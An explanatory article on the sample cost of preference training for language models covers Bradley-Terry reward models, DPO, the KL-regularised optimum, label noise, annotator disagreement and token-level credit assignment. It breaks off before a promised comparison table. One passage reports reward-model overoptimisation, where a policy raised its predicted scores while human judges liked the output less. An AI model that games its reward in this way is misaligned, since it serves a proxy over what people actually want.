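# Why preference-based training of language models converges slowly, and how its sample cost can be reduced

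## How preference training works and how its cost is counted

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments of which of two responses is better. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from answering a user helpfully and truthfully. Helpfulness is hard to write as a formula and hard for people to score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, while comparisons were almost as useful for training.

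The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The cost of RLHF depends on what one counts, so the steps of the process matter.

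### From comparisons to a reward model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Developers keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model, to measure how far later training has moved the model. The model they continue to train is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The notation pi(y | x) means the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ref(y | x) means the same probability under the reference model.

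Next, the developers sample two responses to one prompt and ask a labeler, who may be a person or another model, which is better. The answer is one comparison, or label. To get from labels to something an algorithm can maximise, they assume that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference in reward matters to who wins:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

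This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

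A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise the following loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. It depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). This ambiguity is harmless, and DPO, the shortcut described below, depends on it.

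### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − beta × KL(pi, ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the policy, of log(pi(y | x) / ref(y | x)). It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. Beta sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

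In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for penalising the policy's drift. The penalty keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When they relaxed the penalty, labelers liked the summaries more under light optimisation. As the policy drifted further, the predicted scores kept rising while the labelers' opinion fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

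The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines:

1. For one prompt, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of r − beta × log(pi / ref).
2. Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(pi / ref) − r / beta.
3. Since r / beta is the logarithm of exp(r / beta), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves the average of log[pi / (ref × exp(r / beta))].
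4. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence from the policy to the distribution ref × exp(r / beta) / Z, minus log Z.
5. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

So the best policy is

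optimal(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then normalises the result. It defines the optimum but not how to reach it. The normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for real text, so a training algorithm has to approach the optimum through samples and small updates, and this process converges slowly.

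### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is the bland answer the reference model nearly always gives, B is better but less common, and C is excellent but very rare.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at beta = 0.5 | Optimum at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 | below 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.000002 |
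| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.999998 |

At beta = 0.5 the three multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(6) ≈ 403. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.90, 0.738 and 0.040. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.68, gives the column in the table. At beta = 0.1 the multiplier for C is exp(30), about ten trillion, so C's rarity hardly matters. Rafailov and colleagues used both values, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

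The KL penalty explains the jump. A policy that always answered C would incur a penalty of beta × log(1 / 0.0001), or about 9.2 times beta. At beta = 0.5 the penalty is 4.6, more than the 3 units of reward C brings. At beta = 0.1 it is 0.92, well below that reward. But the policy can only gain from this by finding C, and the reference model writes C once in ten thousand tries. Researchers discuss this difficulty as a problem of coverage, which a later section explains.

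### Two routes to the optimum

RLHF approaches the optimum with a policy gradient. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update moves the parameters in the direction

average over sampled y of (R(x, y) − b(x)) × gradient of log pi(y | x)

R is the reward minus the KL penalty, r(x, y) − beta × log(pi(y | x) / ref(y | x)), and b is a baseline, for instance the mean score of other responses to the same prompt. Responses with R above b become more likely, and those with R below b become less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update the same and makes individual updates less noisy. In the example, the average reward is about 0.1 at the start of training, so sampling C would produce a strong push towards it, with a factor of 2.9, but most batches don't contain C.

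The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several updates from each batch of responses and clips the objective to discourage large changes.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. They solve the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = beta × log(optimal(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + beta × log Z(x)

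The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable Z term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy directly, which they call direct preference optimization (DPO):

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × log[pi(winner | x) / ref(winner | x)] − beta × log[pi(loser | x) / ref(loser | x)])

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with beta × log(pi / ref) in place of the reward. In the example, with beta = 0.5, C is about 240 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference model, and B is about 4.4 times as likely. Multiplying the difference between log 240 and log 4.4 by beta gives 2, which matches the gap between C's reward and B's.

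DPO and the policy gradient use different data. In its original form, DPO trains on offline data, a fixed set of labelled response pairs that developers gather before training begins. The policy gradient uses on-policy data, which are responses generated by the current policy as it changes, because its formula averages over the policy's own responses.

A single RLHF run can use an offline set of labels, collected before training, and still train on on-policy responses, which the reward model scores. Chen and colleagues use "offline" and "online" RLHF to refer to the labels. Ziegler and colleagues compared offline labels with labels that kept arriving during training. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with online labels 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of writing in a given style, online labels made no difference.

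Training can also be more or less on-policy. If PPO makes four updates from one batch, the last three use responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Large systems often go further and run generation and training at the same time, so the trainer always works on slightly outdated responses. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that this did negligible harm once the system corrected for the mismatch. The 2025 edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues more strongly for tolerating the mismatch, because insisting on exact on-policy training slows everything down and perfect synchronisation is technically impossible.

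### Why the feedback is sparse

In supervised fine-tuning, a 40-token demonstration supplies 40 targets, one for each token. In preference training, a labeler reads two 40-token summaries and picks the better one, which provides at most one bit of information. The choice doesn't show which sentence, let alone which token, the labeler based it on.

The reward model improves on this in one respect, because it can score each response without comparing it to another. The score still comes only at the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model rated entire summaries and never the intermediate steps. The policy chooses dozens or thousands of tokens in a row, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and then receives a single score for all of them. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

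Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, argue that this delay makes optimisation harder and increases the number of samples needed. They regard sparse feedback as partly inherent to language, because people seldom judge half a sentence. The KL penalty is an exception because developers can apply it at every token, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but it only pulls the policy back towards the reference model and doesn't measure the quality of the text.

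### What "slow" can mean

People who call preference training slow may mean that it needs too many human labels, generated responses, or update steps, or too much compute. These quantities can differ by orders of magnitude within a single run.

The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues needed few human labels but many generated responses. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters was trained to continue a passage from a book with 24 tokens of cheerful or vividly descriptive text. The researchers bought 5,000 labels, each a choice of the best among four continuations. Training then used 2 million generated responses, or 400 for every label. With batches of 1,024 and four updates per batch, this came to roughly 7,800 update steps. Labelers preferred the result to the untuned model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

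Compute depends on the other costs, but not in a fixed ratio. Generation tends to take most of the time, because a model needs a pass through the network for each token it writes, whereas a reward model can score a finished response in a single pass. Generation takes more than 68.4% of the running time of RLHF according to *RLHFSpec* (2025), and *ReFlow* (2026) puts its share of reinforcement-learning training at around 80%. Responses also vary in length, so the rest of a batch may have to wait for the longest one. The problem has grown with reasoning models, whose answers can be 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long, or longer.

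Whether the total is large depends on the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.) The reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much compute as the fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues list time and cost among the limitations of their work. Their training labels took thousands of labeler hours, and the reinforcement learning of a model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days.

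Many methods use less of one of these resources by using more of another, and the reward model is the original example. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people reward a system directly when it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Once developers have fitted a reward model, it can score any number of new responses without new labels, and the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. As Chaudhari and colleagues describe it, this approach assumes that judging is easier to learn than writing, so that a reward model improves faster with each label than a policy would. Past some point, training on more generated responses raises the scores but makes the text worse, as happened with the drifting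 summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

DPO makes roughly the opposite trade-off. It avoids generating responses during training and keeping a separate reward model in memory, but every update requires a labelled pair, and a response that appears in no pair is never evaluated directly. If C is missing from the data, repeated passes over the labels will never reveal that it was worth 3.

When comparisons come from rankings, a dataset contains considerably fewer separate judgments than comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Comparisons within a ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each ranking together as one training example.

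Running generation and training in parallel, as in *LlamaRL*, reduces wall-clock time but not the number of samples needed. It can even increase that number because, according to *ReFlow*, responses from a policy that is too far out of date make training unstable.

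## How much one comparison reveals

Each comparison between two responses gives at most one bit, so a dataset of 20,000 comparisons holds at most 2,500 bytes about what people want, roughly a page of plain text. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels to train a model to continue book passages cheerfully. Each label picked the best of four continuations, which gives at most two bits, so the whole set held at most 1,250 bytes.

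That is far too little to specify a reward model from scratch. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues had 6 billion parameters, which take up 12 billion bytes at 16 bits each. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general limit: if M candidate reward functions are equally likely to be the true one, no method can reliably identify it until the labels provide about log M of information. Labels can only select among possibilities, and everything else has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining can contribute a lot. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though more than 96% of its training data was in English.

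Most labels carry less than one bit of information. Suppose developers know that one of two responses is better by 1 unit of reward, but have no idea which. A labeler picks the better one 73% of the time, so the label gives only 0.16 bits about which response is better. If the gap is 3 units, the label gives 0.72 bits. If the labeler guesses, the label gives no information, even though guessed labels look as varied as informative ones.

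### Estimating the size of a difference

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from data. Here that number is D, the reward of A minus the reward of B, and the chance that A wins is p = sigmoid(D).

1. If A wins, the log-likelihood is log p, and its slope with respect to D is 1 − p.
2. If B wins, the log-likelihood is log(1 − p), and its slope is −p.
3. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

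A set of n independent comparisons gives n times as much information as one, so the standard error of a good estimate is about 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 100 / (p(1 − p)) labels. The last column of the table instead gives the number of labels needed for a majority vote to pick the better response at least 95% of the time.

| True difference | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Labels to estimate the difference to ±0.1 | Labels to find the better response |
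|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | none is better |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 400 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 | 11 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 1 |

As the difference between two responses grows, ranking them takes fewer labels, but measuring the difference takes more. When the difference is 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons. One label is enough to rank the pair, but distinguishing a difference of 5 from a difference of 6 takes enough comparisons to estimate how rare those upsets are. When the difference is small, a few labels can measure it, but establishing which response is better takes many. Xing shows that no test can avoid this, because the number of labels needed to rank a close pair grows with the inverse square of the difference. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) finds the same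 tradeoff in whole tournaments. Widening the gaps between players strengthens the signal but leaves each player with fewer close opponents, and games against distant opponents add little information.

In practice, developers spread labels over thousands of pairs rather than labeling one pair 2,200 times, and the reward model learns from what those pairs have in common. The table is best read as a measure of how many labels it takes to get a given amount of information, rather than as a labeling plan.

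Beta determines whether developers need to know the sizes of the reward differences or only the order of the responses. In the earlier example with three responses, the optimal policy at beta = 0.5 gives the excellent, rare response C about 2% of the probability. If the reward model scored C at 4 instead of 3, C's share would rise to 15%, even though the ranking is the same. At beta = 0.1, C gets more than 95% whether its score is 2, 3 or 4, so the order is nearly enough.

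### Where the exponential factors come from

As the reward difference D grows, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−D). This is why many theoretical bounds on preference learning contain factors that grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

A proof of such a bound has to show that a model that predicts the labels well also has nearly the right rewards. That step fails where the sigmoid is flat, because very different rewards then predict almost the same labels. The usual proof therefore treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as one at the sigmoid's smallest slope in the permitted range. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, obtain a bound of this kind, with an error inversely proportional to the smallest slope. The number of labels then grows with the inverse square of that slope, or about exp(2 × largest permitted difference). If differences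 can reach 5, the bound requires about 1,400 times as many labels as it would for evenly matched pairs, whereas the table shows a 38-fold increase for the same change.

Most theory for the Bradley-Terry model assumes a bounded range. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization* (2025) explains that this assumption keeps the win probabilities away from 0 and 1.

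The worst case is often avoidable. Suppose A is better than B by 5 and a third response lies halfway between them. Comparing A and B each with the third response and adding the two measured differences takes about 5,700 labels in total, against 15,000 for comparing A and B directly. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) replaces the smallest slope with the actual Fisher information of all the match-ups. For 1,000 items with normally distributed scores, and leaving out constants, an earlier theorem requires more than 9 billion comparisons of each pair, while the new one requires about 125. An algorithm called SE-POPO (described in a later section) removes the exponential factor by choosing its comparisons.

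It is also unclear how often real comparisons are this lopsided. Xing found that the largest gap among 74 pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, was about 1.8, at which the stronger model wins 86% of the time. But these gaps are averages over many prompts, and the gap between two individual responses can be much larger.

### How often labelers agree

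The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels Ouyang and colleagues did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgments in two public datasets and found that annotators clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

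*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for a later dataset in the same series. But its makers had already removed outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement, so the high kappa is partly a result of that filtering.

Many disagreements between annotators are about whether either response is better. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and annotators from the general public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group called a tie and the other chose a response. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five annotators judge 120 pairs and found that in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another chose a response. When an interface forces a choice, annotators who would have called a tie choose almost at random.

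An agreement rate is hard to translate into an error rate because labelers can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72.6% agreement means that e is about 16%. The Bradley-Terry model can produce the same agreement rate without any mistakes. Two labelers who each choose A with probability p disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time, so they would agree 72.6% of the time if every pair differed by about 1.6 in reward.

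The disagreement rate in that second calculation is twice the Fisher information. A developer who throws out every contested pair therefore gets a cleaner dataset but loses the labels that were most informative about the size of reward differences.

### What random errors cost

Suppose now that some accident, such as a misread answer or a slip of the mouse, reverses each label with probability e. The chance of seeing A win becomes

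p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels flipped, a response that should win 95% of the time wins 77% of the time, and a reward model that ignores the flips will estimate a reward difference of 1.2 instead of 3. More labels don't fix this. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same shrinkage for the best policy that DPO could learn from unlimited noisy data.

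Developers who know the flip rate can correct for the shrinkage, but they still need more labels. Fisher information depends on the square of how fast the observed win rate changes with D, so for an evenly matched pair it falls from 1/4 to (1 − 2e)²/4. The number of labels needed therefore rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

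Flipped labels reduce precision more for lopsided pairs, because a rare win by the weaker response looks the same as a flipped label. At a difference of 3, a flip rate of 20% raises the number of labels needed to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.1 from 2,200 to about 24,000. Ranking the same pair still takes few labels, since seven now identify the better response about as reliably as one did before.

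Chowdhury and colleagues arrive at the factor 1 / (1 − 2e)² for a corrected version of DPO, whose loss is

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, the reversed terms cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In a test on writing positive movie reviews, with 10,000 training pairs and a flip rate of 40%, the mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, which matched DPO on clean data. In theory, this much noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 25. That probably caused no visible harm here because the task was easy and 10,000 labels were plenty. The correction also needs a value for e, which developers have to tune, and it assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled.

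Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to identify individual bad labels. They first train with DPO, then reduce the weight of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, reverse those it contradicts most, and train again. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as they flipped more of the labels. Their method's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of DPO trained on clean labels. They also prove a limit on how accurately anyone can identify flipped labels. Even someone who knew the true difference D, and thought a flip as likely as not, would have a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(|D|)) of misjudging whether a given label was flipped. That is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3.

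### When people really disagree

These corrections assume that there is one right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 3 units. A then wins 59% of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of 0.37 under the Bradley-Terry model. That is a near-tie, although nobody in the population is close to indifferent. A population that unanimously preferred A by 3 units, with 40% of its labels flipped, would produce the same win rate. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know who gave which label, or to ask the same person twice.

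There is little data on how often people repeat their own judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate is no higher than the agreement between different labelers at OpenAI, which would suggest that much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. But the sample was only 75 comparisons, the task was unusual (the answers drew on the participants' personal details), and a change from a choice to a tie counted as disagreement.

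Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators' disagreements are real. They read samples of contested pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. But a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a choice after the fact, and that doesn't show that the annotator would make the same choice again. It is harder to dismiss their finding that standard reward models favoured a single response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

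*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators gave ratings, so the figure may not apply to comparisons.

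A forced choice can also create conflict where people would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. At least two responses won majority approval on 79% of 107 prompts. The researchers interpret this as evidence of coexisting cultural perspectives, but the figure alone can't support that, because participants approved 65% of all responses, and independent random approvals at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%.

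Finally, an even split can mean that labelers missed the difference. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be much worse than its rival and still win half the time. Xing models this by multiplying D by an attention factor a, so that A wins with probability sigmoid(a × D). The Fisher information becomes a² × p(1 − p), so halving attention roughly quadruples the labels needed for a close pair. The labels determine only the product a × D, so a small difference can't be told apart from a large one that people overlooked.

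Uneven attention can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because C's flaws are more obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first. Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes and found more than sampling noise would explain, but the best set of scores lost only about 0.001 bits per comparison after correcting for noise. Pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused the inconsistency.

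### Comparisons against rewards

It would be natural to conclude that learning from comparisons is much harder than learning from rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that in one important respect it isn't. Their method puts an interface between the labelers and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. Begin with every reward function that might be true, and fix one response as a baseline.
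2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a response, check whether the remaining functions roughly agree on how it compares with the baseline. If they do, return that value without consulting anyone.
3. If they don't, have labelers compare the response with the baseline many times, and work back from the win rate to the reward difference.
4. Discard the functions that fit the answers badly, and continue.

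The algorithm needs no more generated responses than it would with true rewards. The number of labels it needs is of order d² / (s² × t²), where d measures the complexity of the set of reward functions, s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward range, and t is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. None of these quantities depends directly on the number of generated responses. This is consistent with Ziegler and colleagues' training, which used 400 generated responses for every label.

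The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the initial set, that the researchers know exactly how reward differences translate into choices, and that s is above zero. If s were zero, labelers would never make a mistake, and their choices would reveal a perfect ranking but not the sizes of the reward differences. Those sizes matter when a policy's results are partly down to chance. For example, a ranking isn't enough to determine whether a policy that yields A half the time and C half the time is better than one that always yields B. A language model can choose its response outright, but the sizes still matter because of the KL penalty.

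"Not much harder" also refers to the number of generated responses, and the number of labels needed can still be huge. In the Bradley-Terry model, s shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows, so 1 / s² is 16 when all responses are equally good and about 23,000 when reward differences reach 5. Nobody has a useful value of d for a reward model built on a large neural network.

Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward function can represent, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. There may then be no best response, so they look for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Such a policy, called a von Neumann winner, always exists if the policy may randomise. They find it by training two copies of the learner against each other.

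## One score for a whole response

The policy gradient has to turn one score for a whole response into a change in the probability of every token. It gives all the tokens the same credit or blame, and relies on averaging over many responses to separate the tokens that raised the score from those that lowered it.

### A single update

For each sampled response, the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by R − b, the score after the KL penalty minus the baseline. Researchers call this multiplier the advantage. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and every token gets the same multiplier:

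(R − b) × sum over t of gradient of log pi(token t | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the policy writes an otherwise good 100-token recipe with one wrong token, the oven temperature, and the response scores 2 below the baseline. All 100 tokens get the multiplier −2, including the 99 sensible ones. When the policy gets the temperature right in other samples, similar sensible tokens get a positive multiplier. Over many responses, the updates to those tokens cancel, while the updates to the temperature add up.

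On average the update points exactly the right way, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. The proof is short:

1. The expected score is the sum, over all possible responses, of pi(y | x) × R(y).
2. Its gradient is the sum of R(y) × gradient of pi(y | x).
3. The gradient of pi equals pi × gradient of log pi, so this sum is the average of R × gradient of log pi over responses sampled from the policy.
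4. Subtracting b removes b × the sum of the gradients of pi(y | x). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the baseline changes nothing on average.

The last step works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response, but the choice of baseline affects the noise. If scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the squared multiplier averages 101 without a baseline and 1 with a baseline of 10. Training without the baseline would need roughly 100 times as many responses for an equally precise update.

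### How the noise grows with length

Even a perfect baseline for the prompt leaves a lot of noise, because each token's multiplier also depends on all the other tokens. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace this noise to two causes. The sum of the token gradients behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with the length of the response, and a single final score multiplies every term in the sum.

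Suppose a response has T tokens, each independently good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability, and its score is the sum of these values. One token's contribution has variance 1 and the score has variance T, so the correlation between them is 1/√T. The standard error of a correlation measured on n responses is about 1/√n. The correlation is therefore two standard errors above zero when n is about 4T.

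| Tokens (T) | Correlation of one token with the score | Responses needed to see it | Good tokens in an above-average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 40 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 400 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4,000 | 51.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 50.4% |

With 100 tokens, an update from one above-average response reinforces about 54 good tokens and 46 bad ones, so most of the update is noise. Training can still make progress before each good token can be identified with confidence, because the same 400 responses provide evidence about all 100 tokens at once.

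Real text is usually easier than this, because most tokens aren't fifty-fifty choices. Li and colleagues measure how strongly a token can move the model's outputs as 1 − 2p plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all candidate tokens, where p is the probability of the chosen token. For a fifty-fifty choice, this is 0.5. If the policy gives one token 99% and another 1%, the measure averages about 0.02. A 100-token response with ten uncertain choices therefore behaves more like the first row of the table than the second. The exception is when the policy picks the 1% token, which raises the measure to almost 2. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies such rare choices as a source of very large, noisy updates in long tasks.

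### A learned value function

PPO normally tackles the noise by training a second network, the value function or critic, to predict the final score from a partial response. Write V(t) for its prediction just before token t. If the prediction goes up after a token, the token was probably a good one. The change is

delta(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

where r(t) is any reward that arrives at token t, normally just the KL penalty until the reward model's score arrives at the end. PPO then combines the changes into an advantage for each token:

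A(t) = delta(t) + lambda × delta(t+1) + lambda² × delta(t+2) + …

When lambda is 1, the predictions in the middle cancel, and A(t) is the total remaining reward minus V(t). This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the critic is. When lambda is 0, A(t) includes only the change at token t. In the coin-flip example, a perfect critic with lambda at 0 would remove the noise from all other tokens. With lambda at 1, it would remove only the noise from earlier tokens, which halves the noise variance on average.

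Real critics fall well short of this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that scoring only the last token makes it hard for the critic to learn accurate values for the other tokens. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that on mathematical reasoning, PPO's critic barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested the tradeoff in RLHF by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model for helpful and harmless dialogue. Reward was highest with lambda at 1 and fell steadily as lambda decreased, so the critic's errors hurt training more than its noise reduction helped.

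One response is to build a better critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, and finds that it ranks candidate actions more reliably. The drawback is that the critic must also generate text.

PPO's clipping also works token by token. For each one, the algorithm maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − eps, 1 + eps) × A)

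where ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With eps at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops getting pushed once its probability has risen by 20%. Ahmadian and colleagues found that this clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their runs, and that removing it slightly improved the results.

### Baselines from other responses

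If the critic is unreliable, developers can do without it and sample several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

advantage of response i = R(i) − average of R over the other k − 1 responses

Leaving response i out of its own baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Because the baseline averages only k − 1 scores, it is noisy, and the resulting noise variance is about k/(k − 1) times what it would be with a perfect prompt-level baseline. This factor is 2 for two responses and 1.33 for four, so the first few responses give most of the benefit. A larger k also means fewer prompts for the same number of generated responses.

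Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the average of the whole group and also divides by its standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Including response i in the mean is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that it only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (k − 1)/k, a reduction of 1.6% with the 64 responses per question used in *DeepSeekMath*. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. If one response in 64 is correct, it gets an advantage of 7.9, whereas a correct response in an evenly split group gets 1. This helps if rare successes are worth learning from. But with two responses, scores of 2.00 and 2.02 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 4, so GRPO can magnify meaningless differences. A later section covers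 other problems caused by small score differences.

Neither method needs a critic in memory, but both give every token in a response the same advantage. When a solution fails because of one mistake after nine correct steps, training therefore makes all ten steps less likely.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each method's output beat a reference response. Plain REINFORCE here means the basic policy gradient with a running average of past scores as its baseline.

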